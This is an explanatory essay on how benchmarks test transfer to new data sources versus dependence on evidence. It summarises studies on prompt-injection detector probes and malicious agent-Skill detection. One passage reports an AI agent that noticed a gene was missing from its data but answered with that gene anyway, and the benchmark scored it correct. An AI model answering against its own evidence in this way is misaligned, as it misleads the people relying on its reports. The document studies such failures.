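# Held-out-source tests and counterfactual edits: what each measures and which a benchmark should report

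## Two questions a benchmark can ask about a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known correct answers. Researchers count how many items a model gets right and use that score to compare models or to decide whether one is ready for some job. The score doesn't show whether the model would do as well on items written by other people, or whether it based its answers on the part of each item that should determine them. Researchers have a separate test for each question, and it is easy to mistake a result from one test for an answer to the other question.

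Suppose a model reads short notes about parcels and classifies each delivery as late or on time. One note, written by office staff, reads "Promised 3 March. Arrived 5 March. Apology sent." The correct answer is "late", and the two dates are the *evidence*, the part of the input that determines the correct answer under the task's rules. The *task semantics* is the rule that leads from the evidence to the answer, here that a parcel is late if it arrived after the promised day and on time otherwise. A *source* is where an item's text comes from, with its habits of wording and style. The developers had only office notes to fit the model to, so the notes are the familiar source. The firm now wants to run the model on a new source, emails from customers, who write things like "you said the 3rd and it turned up on the 5th", but the rule for lateness is the same.

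In the office notes, staff nearly always write "apology sent" when a parcel was late and hardly ever otherwise. The phrase predicts the answer but doesn't make it correct, since a clerk may also apologise for a crushed box that came on time. A feature like this is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which made the term standard, defines it more narrowly, as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ. The definition here doesn't require failure, because whether a shortcut fails on a new source has to be tested. If customers also mention apologies mostly when parcels are late, the phrase will still predict lateness in their emails, even though it isn't what makes the answer correct.

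### What a random test split leaves open

Developers usually test a model by shuffling the data they have, fitting the model to most of it and scoring it on the rest. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that when training and test items come independently from one distribution, this score is a reasonable estimate of performance on more data of the same kind, because every correlation that held in training reappears in the test. Those correlations include the apology phrase.

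Suppose the firm holds back 1,000 office notes, half of them about late parcels. The phrase appears in 490 of the 500 late notes and in 10 of the others. A model that checks only for the phrase gets 980 notes right. So does a model that uses the dates but misclassifies 20 notes with odd abbreviations. Both score 98%, so the firm cannot tell from the scores which model will do well on the emails, or which one uses the dates.

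Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with pictures. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could separate them by shape, by location or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and a test on pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

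Real datasets contain shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays using only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 under random cross-validation within the training pool. On the dataset's official test split, which differed measurably from the training pool, it scored 0.496, about the same as guessing (0.5).

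Text datasets have the same problem, and it is harder to remove from them. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news corpus whose genuine articles all come from one newswire and whose fake ones come from other outlets. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 1.000. Without the subject labels, the newswire's name or the duplicate articles, a simple linear classifier still scored 0.981 on a random split, and 0.926 after the thousand most predictive words were also deleted. The remaining signal was house style, which is spread over the whole text. Models trained on this corpus ranked true and false statements barely better than chance when Verma tested them on an independently built set of fact-checked political statements.

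How much a random split inflates a model's score depends on what the training and test items share. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, measured this with 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts, changing only how they divided the pages. The model identified the correct script type on 97% of pages when training included other pages from the same manuscripts, and on 54% when it did not. Readers cannot check many published datasets for such sharing. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the 128 datasets in a standard archive for time-series classification and found 106 in which training and test data share a source or an identical item, or in which the documentation is too thin to rule out a shared source.

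In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give good reason to think that models with equal scores can still differ substantially. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then tuned each of the five models 20 times for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training runs differed only in their random seeds, which fix the arbitrary choices in training. All hundred final models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test.

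D'Amour and colleagues then ran the hundred models on twelve harder test sets. One of these, HANS, breaks a known shortcut. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, one tends to follow from the other, but in HANS this need not be so. On most of the twelve sets, scores varied far more than on the standard test. They were also only weakly related to the standard score, with a rank correlation of 0.07 for HANS and at most 0.43 for the others. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on familiar data, such as the test set from a random split.

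The spread is sometimes smaller. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets that each contain several training domains, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6% on new domains and 2.0% on familiar ones, excluding two datasets with small test groups. *WILDS* tentatively attributes this to varied training data and a validation set from a new domain, which together narrow the choice of models. If so, a firm with notes from ten offices would benefit more than a firm with notes from one.

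### Three kinds of stress test

So the firm needs to answer two questions, which it cannot do with its shuffled notes. The first, about *transfer*, is whether the model's performance on the notes carries over to the emails. The second, about *dependence*, is whether the model's answer would have been different if only the dates had been different.

The 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues illustrates how the two questions differ. It reviews what they call stress tests, which check a stated expectation about a model by observing its outputs on specially chosen inputs. They sorted these tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. Researchers on fairness, image recognition and language had already been using these kinds of evaluation for years, often without comparing them. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer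 prediction, still uses this classification to describe common stress tests.

A stratified evaluation sorts an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores of the groups. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model for skin conditions, comparing its accuracy across skin types. The firm could compare depots, or it could sort by the apology phrase and look at late notes that lack it. The example above has ten such notes, and the model that looks only for the phrase gets them all wrong. This is a useful clue, but the ten notes may be unusual in other ways (perhaps one new clerk wrote them all). They were also all written by the office, and none of their dates were changed, so the comparison doesn't test the model on emails or on edited notes.

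Shifted and contrastive evaluations are the ones that bear on transfer and dependence.

A shifted evaluation measures average performance on test data that differ from the training data in a specified way. Researchers can create this difference in many ways, such as altering every input, as the image benchmark ImageNet-C does by adding simulated snow or blur to photographs, or collecting new data with another instrument. They can also keep the items and change only how often a shortcut accompanies each answer. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does this by scoring models on one split where the shortcut lines up with the label as it did in training, another where the association is reversed, and a third where there is none.

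Testing on the customers' emails is a kind of shifted evaluation called a *held-out-source split*. The test items come from a source that nobody used to fit or tune the model, and the task semantics stay the same. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) reports a similar test on essays by language learners. Small classifiers were trained on the internal states of language models to predict each writer's proficiency level. Agreement with the official levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 when a whole collection of essays was kept out of training. Unlike the parcel rule, which is simple enough to hold fixed, the method for assigning levels varied between collections, so some of the drop may come from that change rather than from differences in the writing.

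In a contrastive evaluation, the researcher changes something in a single input and compares the model's output before and after. For the note above, the firm might change "Arrived 5 March" to "Arrived 2 March" and leave the rest alone, including the apology. The correct answer is now "on time", so this is an *answer-changing edit*. Or it might delete "Apology sent" and keep the dates. "Late" is still correct, so this is an *answer-preserving edit*. Both are *counterfactual edits*, which change one chosen factor and hold the rest fixed to see how the output responds. The model that relies only on the phrase "Apology sent" gets both edited notes wrong. It still answers "late" after the first edit and switches to "on time" after the second.

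Shifted and contrastive evaluations can even use the same altered data, and then the difference lies in what the researcher compares. D'Amour and colleagues did this with hospital records. They had 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, all with nearly the same score on ordinary test data. They moved each patient's timeline to another time of day, and in a further condition also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. A model that tracked the patient's physiology should have made much the same predictions. (The edit is not perfectly clean, as they note, because kidney function does vary somewhat over the day.)

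On the shifted reading, which averages over all the altered records, performance was worse and the 15 versions differed more from one another. D'Amour and colleagues also followed individual predictions from the original record to the altered one, for two versions that differed only in their random seed. These comparisons showed, as the averages could not, that one version was far more sensitive than the other to the time of day and the pattern of tests, and that the two versions' decisions mostly flipped at different moments for different patients.

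### Predicting well and depending on the evidence

A model predicts lateness well if its answers are usually right on the texts it receives. It depends on the dates if changing them would change its answer. The model that looks for "apology sent" predicts well for as long as the staff keep their habit, but changing the dates in a note never changes its answer. A model can also depend on the dates and still predict badly, for example because it reads 3/4 as 3 April when the office means 4 March.

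Some researchers now routinely measure the two separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training methods meant to steer image classifiers away from shortcuts. It first checks whether the classifiers do better when the shortcut no longer holds. It then checks whether they have come to rely more on the object, by masking each image until only the object or only the shortcut is left. The change in reliance was weaker and less consistent when the shortcut was a colour spread over the whole image than when it occupied a separate patch.

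In medicine the gap can be wide. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 diagnostic questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of them correctly with the image missing, compared with 20% for guessing. For 40 questions, they also replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but the original 83.3% still does not show how often GPT-5's answers depended on the image.

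More recent models have not closed the gap. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents 18 questions about single-cell biology and the data needed to answer them. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. The 95% fell to 41% when Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or reported missing evidence when they removed the relevant evidence, and followed the evidence when they reversed it. They also prove that more careful scoring of the original run would not solve the problem, because for any such run there could be two agents that behave identically in it and differ once the data change.

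In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies a certain type of cell, after Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". The benchmark marked this answer fully correct.

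## The held-out-source split and what it measures

The parcel firm could run its held-out-source test once, by fitting a model on office notes and scoring it on emails. It can learn more by repeating the test with more sources. Suppose it has lateness reports from office notes, drivers' messages, call transcripts and customers' emails. It fits a model on three of these sources, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each source has been the test set once. Researchers call this *leave-one-source-out* testing, or *leave-one-dataset-out* when each source is a dataset.

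Let K be the number of sources and Dᵢ the items from source i. The firm fits a model f₋ᵢ on every source except i, then scores it on Dᵢ with some measure M, such as accuracy. The score for source i is

Sᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

and the overall score is the average,

S = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / K.

Each Sᵢ comes from a different model, and the firm will probably use none of these models because it will want to fit its final model on all K sources. The average of the Sᵢ describes the method used to build the models rather than any one of them.

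### What the average estimates

Say the firm's four models get 95% on 6,000 office notes, 92% on 3,000 drivers' messages, 80% on 600 transcripts and 73% on 400 emails. The plain average is 85%. If the firm pools all 10,000 predictions instead, it gets 92%, because nine items in ten come from the two sources with the highest scores. Pooling weights each source by how many items the firm collected from it. The firm should use the plain average to estimate accuracy on a fifth source.

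That average applies only to a fifth source that resembles the first four about as much as they resemble one another. The K sources must be roughly a random sample from a larger population of sources. Geras and Sutton showed in 2013 that, under this condition, the average is an unbiased estimate of performance on a new source.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside to stand in for a new hospital, estimated performance from the other four, and compared the estimate with the actual result on the fifth. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher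 than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all four sources together, overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of model. Leave-one-source-out testing had an average error between −0.03 and 0.004, but its errors usually varied more from one hospital to the next, so it can still be badly wrong for the hospital about to install the model. For the type of model with the largest overestimate, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.14 with leave-one-source-out testing and 0.11 with ordinary cross-validation.

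The parcel firm has the same difficulty. Its four scores have a standard deviation of about ten points, so the standard error of the average is about five. Even that estimate is rough, because the four models share most of their training data.

The split also tends to underestimate the final model's performance slightly, because each test model trains on one source fewer. How much this matters depends on what the missing source would have added. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) left single collections of recordings out of a speech recogniser's training. On the Common Voice collection, the recogniser got 19.6% of characters wrong with that collection in its training and 33.5% without it. A recogniser trained on just one other collection, which covered all the same languages, got 43.4% wrong. It also had less training data than the recogniser that scored 33.5%,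 so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

*WILDS* selects datasets on which a change of domain causes a large drop in performance, and lists others, where it does not, in an appendix. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it means that the average drop on *WILDS* is not an estimate of the drop a developer should expect from a new source in general.

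### When the split is a test of transfer

A held-out-source score measures transfer only if three conditions hold, each of which can be hard to meet: the held-out source has the same task semantics as the training sources, its wording and style are different, and no part of it was used for fitting or tuning.

Keeping the task semantics fixed across sources can take a lot of work. One of the five sources of heart recordings used a different diagnostic vocabulary from the rest, so Leinonen and colleagues translated its codes with the help of two cardiologists. One label had no counterpart in that vocabulary, and for the abnormal recordings they filled it in with a model fitted to the other four sources. That source's reference answers for this label are therefore partly model predictions.

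Sometimes nobody can do it after the fact. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan studied collections of language learners' essays. In one, each writer's level came from the course they were attending, and in another it came from 37 judges who compared essays in pairs.

A developer can check whether the style is new. Leinonen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the source of each recording. If all five sources had the same distribution, it could do no better than chance. Similarly, if a classifier can't tell the firm's emails from its notes, holding out the emails is not very different from a random split. But if it can tell them apart, that doesn't prove the style is new, since a classifier might recognise a source only by how common each answer is in it.

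Developers also have to decide what counts as one source. Leinonen and colleagues merged databases that came from the same place. If they had kept these databases separate, a model could have been trained on part of a hospital's data and then tested on another part as if it came from a new hospital.

Published work leaves the condition on fitting and tuning unclear more often than the other conditions. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several datasets and divided them into training, validation and "holdout" test sets, with every dataset represented in each. Despite the name, this is a random split. In a separate test on held-out domains, only some of the learned patterns carried over.

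*The Formalism Trap* (2026) is a borderline case. It describes a classifier that predicts when an AI judge will fail, with one of three datasets held out at a time. But the study used all three datasets to fix the classifier's 531 input categories before holding one out, so that the inputs would be consistent between runs. This is a much milder problem than fitting to the held-out answers, but a developer facing an unfamiliar source would not have a list of categories built partly from that source.

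Choosing a setting by its held-out score also breaks the condition. If the firm tries ten thresholds and keeps the one that works best on the emails, it has tuned the model on the emails.

### Held out from what?

When the firm fits a model from scratch, "held out" means left out of the training data. The term is less clear for a large language model, because its developers have already trained it on much of the web. That training data may include thousands of customer complaints, and even the test items and their answers, but outsiders can rarely check whether it does.

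"Held out" only has a meaning relative to some later step. If the firm fine-tunes the model on notes, the emails are held out from fine-tuning. If it puts five notes with their answers in the prompt, the emails are held out from the prompt examples. If it fits a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input, the emails are held out from the probe. If it fits nothing and gives no examples, it can say only that nobody looked at the emails while writing the instructions or designing the benchmark. That is worth reporting, but it isn't evidence that the style is new to the model.

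Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan present their held-out test as a way to separate biases in the probe's training from biases in the language model's. All nine of their essay collections are openly available, so the language models may have been trained on them. Even so, the probes' lead over a baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words fell from 0.141 on the random split to 0.043 with a collection held out.

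Possible exposure to the held-out source in pretraining makes a good score harder to interpret than a poor one. A model that does well may have transferred what it learned from the other sources, or it may have seen the held-out source in pretraining. Exposure is less likely to explain a poor score, because it would normally have raised it.

### Fomin's 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurement of the gap between a random split and a held-out-source split. The task is to classify prompts to a language model as malicious or benign. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. For each prompt, he recorded the internal state of Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message, and he fitted a logistic regression to these records. He merged one small dataset with a larger one that shared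 its instructions, leaving 17 sources to hold out.

The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, with prompts from every dataset on both sides of the split, and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. It was 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. The classifier therefore ranked a malicious and a benign prompt in the wrong order about 4 times in 1,000 under cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 on held-out datasets.

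The gap varied a great deal between datasets. For the six with official test sets, Fomin compared accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was absent from training:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
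| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of prompts, and the deepset figure for the familiar dataset uses only 116, so the smaller gaps are not precise. But a developer could not have predicted from the familiar-dataset column that accuracy would fall 25 points on jayavibhav and hardly at all on safeguard. Across all 17 sources, held-out accuracy ranged from 43% to 99.6%.

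A classifier can label many prompts in this collection correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, regardless of what the prompts ask for. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, and these eleven supply about 61% of the prompts. Based on Fomin's counts, a rule that always gave the more common label in a prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time.

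Recognising the dataset turns out to be easy. Fomin trained another classifier to name it, and this was right for 96.6% of prompts, where always naming the largest dataset would be right for about 14%. (The 96.6% comes from a processed version of the internal state. On the raw version, which the main classifier used, the figure was 89.1%.)

Single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap, however. When Fomin looked only at datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and left out one that is 95% malicious, the gap was still 12.5 points. He also doesn't say that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features he had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and performance can drop on a new source for several other reasons.

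Fomin computed the 0.912 by ranking the held-out predictions of all 17 classifiers together, because AUC needs both classes and most of these datasets have only one. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the joint ranking gets worse even where each separates the two classes well, and part of the 8.4-point gap may come from this. One of the four kinds of malicious prompt has only one dataset devoted to it, so holding that dataset out removes a kind of content as well as a style. However, about a tenth of the prompts, all benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, which should have made the held-out test slightly easier.

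Fomin found the same pattern with three other language models, with gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. For these models, he chose the layer and text position by held-out accuracy, which is a mild form of tuning on the test source. On Llama, where he reports the alternatives, held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on this choice. The held-out scores for the other three models are therefore probably a little too high, and the true gaps a little larger than reported.

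### Predicting a model's errors on unfamiliar questions

A second case, from November 2026, had less discouraging results. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Each probe uses the model's internal state just before the model starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be wrong. They used nine collections of medical questions and five of reading-comprehension questions, about 9,000 questions in all. Another language model marked the medical answers against reference answers, and a word-overlap rule marked the rest.

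They began with probes fitted to one collection. On new questions from the same collection, the AUC averaged 0.624 for medicine and 0.759 for reading comprehension. On a different collection of the same type, it averaged 0.558 and 0.709. Across the 72 medical pairings, it ranged from 0.378, which is worse than guessing, to 0.808.

Then they fitted each probe to all the collections of one type except the one being tested. The AUC on the held-out collection averaged 0.627 for medicine and 0.763 for reading comprehension. Probes fitted to the test collection's own questions scored 0.637 and 0.759, so on average holding out the source barely changed the AUC. But a pooled medical probe was trained on about eight times as many questions as a single-collection one, so the gain may come as much from the amount of training data as from its variety.

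Jafar and colleagues followed the rules for a transfer test closely. They tuned each probe only on the collections it was fitted to, and gave every test collection equal weight. They warn that their confidence intervals apply only to these collections, not to future ones. Three of the medical collections had only 8 to 10 wrong answers among their 130 test questions, so their individual scores are very uncertain.

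The study also tested the probes across tasks, which is not a held-out-source test. The average AUC was 0.500 when the medical probes predicted reading comprehension errors and 0.489 when the reading comprehension probes predicted medical errors. Because the question type, the presence of a passage and the marking rule all changed together, the result shows that these probes don't work across tasks, but not how well they work on a new style.

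The comparison with a probe fitted to the test collection itself is worth copying. Jafar and colleagues use it because a new source can be harder or easier than the old one, which can make a drop from the score on the old source misleading. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that one simple probe, fitted to trivia questions, had an AUC of 0.54 on trivia and 0.67 on each of two other question sets, probably because those sets were easier. On another language model, the strongest probe fell from 0.81 on trivia to 0.74 and 0.65 on the same two sets.

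Some probes transfer with little loss even from a single source. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. When fitted to GSM8K and tested on OlympiadBench, both sets of mathematics problems, it did nearly as well as a probe fitted to OlympiadBench. The loss was slightly larger in the other direction. Large drops like Fomin's are common, but they can't be assumed without running the test.

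### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the firm can't get any emails and asks someone to paraphrase its test notes instead. If none of those notes were in the training data, this is a weak test of transfer, because little changes except the wording. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of the shortcut, so "Apology sent" becomes "we have said sorry" and still accompanies the same answers. The paraphrased notes also mention only what the clerks chose to mention.

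Jafar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto that fits this reasoning, in which probes on medical questions lost more on a new collection than on the same material in a different register. Passing a paraphrase test is therefore much weaker evidence than passing a test on emails. (Paraphrases have a separate use as a baseline for judging the effect of an edit.)

If the original notes were in the training data, a paraphrase test partly tests memory. Such overlap can be accidental. Jafar and colleagues found 29 pairs of nearly identical questions shared between two of their medical collections, including paraphrased exam questions with one version in training and the other in the test. When they repeated the test with related collections held out together, the average AUC on the four collections involved changed only from 0.577 to 0.587, so the overlap appears to have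 made little difference here.

Translations can also leak test scenarios into training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study that fits probes to Chinese and English versions of the same scenarios, keeps the two languages in separate runs so that no probe trains on a translation of a scenario it is later tested on. With that precaution, a translated test set counts as a new source and is a bigger change than a paraphrase. But the translator has to preserve the evidence, because misreading a date such as 3/4 can change the correct answer.

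If new annotators only relabel the old texts, the source stays the same. The model receives the same inputs, so a different score reflects disagreement about the labels. New writers, however, can make a new source. For example, a new clerk who never apologises counts as one, even at the same desk.

Newer items from the same website are usually better described as a test over time, because the site's layout, regular contributors and house rules may all be unchanged. *WILDS* lists Amazon and Yelp reviews from later periods in its appendix of shifts that caused no performance drop, whereas Amazon reviews by new reviewers did cause one and went into the benchmark. Newer items do have an advantage over most other test sets for language models, because items that people wrote after the model's training ended are also held out from pretraining, at least as individual items.

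Text from another generating model can count as a new source, since language models differ in their typical wording. But if the firm has one model write its training notes and a second write the test notes, and gives both the same instructions and the same five examples, the notes may be so alike that the test set barely counts as a new source. Fomin warns that held-out tests understate the drop in real use when the datasets share a methodology, and two generators with the same prompt are an extreme case. The firm can train a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and if the classifier can't, the firm should find another source.

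## Why accuracy falls on a new source

Suppose the firm's model gets 92% of office notes right but only 78% of customers' emails. (These figures, like all the others about parcels, are invented.) The model could have relied on a shortcut, such as "apology sent", which customers rarely write, but the drop could also have other causes. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, cites large drops between datasets as evidence that many reported gains come from quirks of particular datasets. It also notes that these datasets define hate speech differently, which would lower the score even of a model that used no shortcuts.

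A shortcut could cause the 14-point drop. So could any of these:

- The emails are harder. Customers leave out the promised date or muddle two orders, so any model would get more of them wrong.
- The class mix is different. Customers write mostly about late parcels, and the model was always worse at those.
- The labels follow a different rule. Whoever labelled the emails allowed a day's grace before calling a parcel late.
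- The wording is unfamiliar. The model compares the dates whenever it can read them, but it can't read "a week last Tuesday".

Several of these may be true at once, and the score of 78% doesn't show which.

### Comparing with a model trained on the new source

To find out whether the emails are simply harder, the firm can make the same kind of comparison as Jafar and colleagues, using a reference model of the same type trained on emails and tested on other emails. Suppose it gets 80%:

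| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Notes | 92% |
| Notes | Emails | 78% |
| Emails | Emails | 80% |

The first model lost 14 points by moving to emails, yet it is only 2 points behind a model that learned from emails. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the 14 points the *source drop* and the 2 points the *target drop*. The difference between them is the gap in difficulty, measured by how well each model does on its own source:

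source drop = target drop + gap in difficulty

14 = 2 + (92 − 80)

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, each with five or six domains, such as product types or article topics. Every domain had enough labelled data to train a model, so they could test each pair of domains in both directions. They covered more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. Some were small models fine-tuned on one domain, and the rest were large language models from 2023, prompted with a few examples from one domain.

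The source drop and the target drop have the same average over all pairs of domains in both directions, because every shift to a harder domain has a matching shift to an easier one. The averages differ when researchers test only on hard new sources, as many do. In a toy example with three domains from Calderon and colleagues, both drops average 2.5 points over all six shifts. Over the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages 1.7.

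For the fine-tuned models, the results in points of each task's score were:

| Task | Average drop | Standard deviation of source drop | Standard deviation of target drop | Variation in source drop explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Natural language inference | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 83% |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | 23.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 27% |
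| Question answering | 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 75% |
| Question generation | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Summarisation | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 95% |
| Title generation | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 92% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop probably reflects a harder domain rather than a real failure to transfer. Part of this pattern follows from the definition of source drop, which includes the gap in difficulty as one of its two components. The conclusion is weakest for the two kinds of sentiment analysis, which have the largest average drops and where difficulty explains only about a third of the variation or less. But even on these tasks, source drop and target drop differed greatly for some models. GPT-4's worst source drop on sentiment towards particular aspects was 28.9 points, while its worst target drop was 6.9.

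A firm that looked only for a drop in score could also make the opposite mistake and miss a model's weakness on the new domain. In many of the shifts, the model scored higher because the new domain was easier, but it still did worse than a model trained on that domain.

The reference model may learn shortcuts peculiar to emails, which would raise its score and exaggerate the target drop. Or it may have too few emails to learn from, which would lower its score and understate the drop. With 400 test emails, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a target drop of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

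A small target drop doesn't show that the model uses the dates, since both models may be relying on apologies. A different class mix, a different labelling rule or unfamiliar wording can each cause a large target drop, even if the model uses no shortcut.

### When the class mix changes

Suppose the model is right about 96% of on-time parcels and 76% of late ones, whether it reads notes or emails. If 20% of the notes are about late parcels, its accuracy on notes is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 76 = 92%. If 90% of the emails are about late parcels, because few customers write to report an on-time delivery, its accuracy on emails is 0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × 76 = 78%. Accuracy is 14 points lower on emails even though the model is equally good at each kind of parcel in both sources.

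A reference model would be misleading here. One trained on these emails could get 90% accuracy by always answering "late", which would give a target drop of at least 12 points. The firm should instead compare its model's accuracy separately for late and on-time parcels.

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. The benchmark tests whether a detector can recognise malicious Skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that give an AI agent a new ability. It combines public collections into 9,740 Skills, of which 7,505 are malicious. It scores detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.932 on a random split and 0.665 on three sources held out together.

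Another test held out, one at a time, the four sources that contain enough malicious and benign Skills. The last column of the table below is recalculated from the two error rates, as if each source had equal numbers of malicious and benign Skills.

| Source held out | Malicious / benign | Malicious Skills caught | Benign Skills flagged | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 at an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
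| AgentTrap | 86 / 45 | 67% | 93% | 0.351 | 0.31 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,783 / 1,643 | 85% | 76% | 0.529 | 0.50 |
| ATR Skill Security | 21 / 455 | 95% | 63% | 0.329 | 0.63 |
| SkillFortifyBench | 90 / 90 | 100% | 50% | 0.733 | 0.73 |

ATR Skill Security has the lowest macro-F1 of the four sources, but it would have the second highest if malicious and benign Skills were evenly mixed. It has only 21 malicious Skills, so false alarms outnumber correct detections. However, the range across the four sources would be about as wide with an even mix, so class mix doesn't explain most of it.

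Wang and colleagues decline to average the four rows because the label mixes differ so much. They treat the spread as evidence that difficulty depends on the source, not as an estimate for unseen sources in general.

They also tested two explanations for the fall from 0.932 to 0.665. When they removed malicious Skills until the classes were equal in size in both the training and test data, the classifier scored 0.925 on the random split and 0.710 on the held-out sources. When they removed seven kinds of telltale text left over from the construction of some datasets, it scored 0.914 and 0.662. Neither the class mix nor those shortcuts explain most of the gap.

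### When the labels follow a different rule

If the labels on the new source's emails follow a different rule, the task has changed. A model that applied the old rule perfectly would lose points, so the test no longer measures transfer alone.

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained BERT on each of three hate-speech datasets and tested it on the other two. Its AUC averaged 0.672 over the six pairings. After further training on 2,000 human-labelled posts from the test dataset's pool, it averaged 0.891. The improvement could come from learning new wording, a new labelling rule or both.

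The rules for labeling hate differ between datasets. HateVal covers only hate against women and immigrants. Davidson has separate labels for hate speech, offensive language and neither, which Shubeli and colleagues had to reduce to two. They counted a tweet as hate if most annotators called it hate speech, or if most called it offensive and at least one called it hate speech. As a result, 69.8% of the tweets in Davidson's hate class are ones that most annotators had called offensive. From the third dataset, HateXplain, they left out posts that most annotators had called offensive.

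Other researchers group the same labels differently. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts HateXplain's offensive posts as hate, which makes 59% of the dataset's test posts hateful, compared with 40.6% under the rule Shubeli and colleagues used.

Even so, the rules probably don't explain all of BERT's poor transfer. Shubeli and colleagues also asked Meta's LLaMA-3 whether each post was hateful, without training it on any of the three datasets, and its AUC averaged 0.874. If the datasets' rules conflicted badly, a single notion of hate speech could hardly match all three so well. But LLaMA-3 may have seen the datasets in pretraining, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a post hateful, so it can miss rules that differ only in strictness. The threshold did matter for LLaMA-3's yes-or-no labels. Of its confident labels,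 35.2% disagreed with HateXplain, nearly always because LLaMA-3 had labelled a post hateful and the annotators had not.

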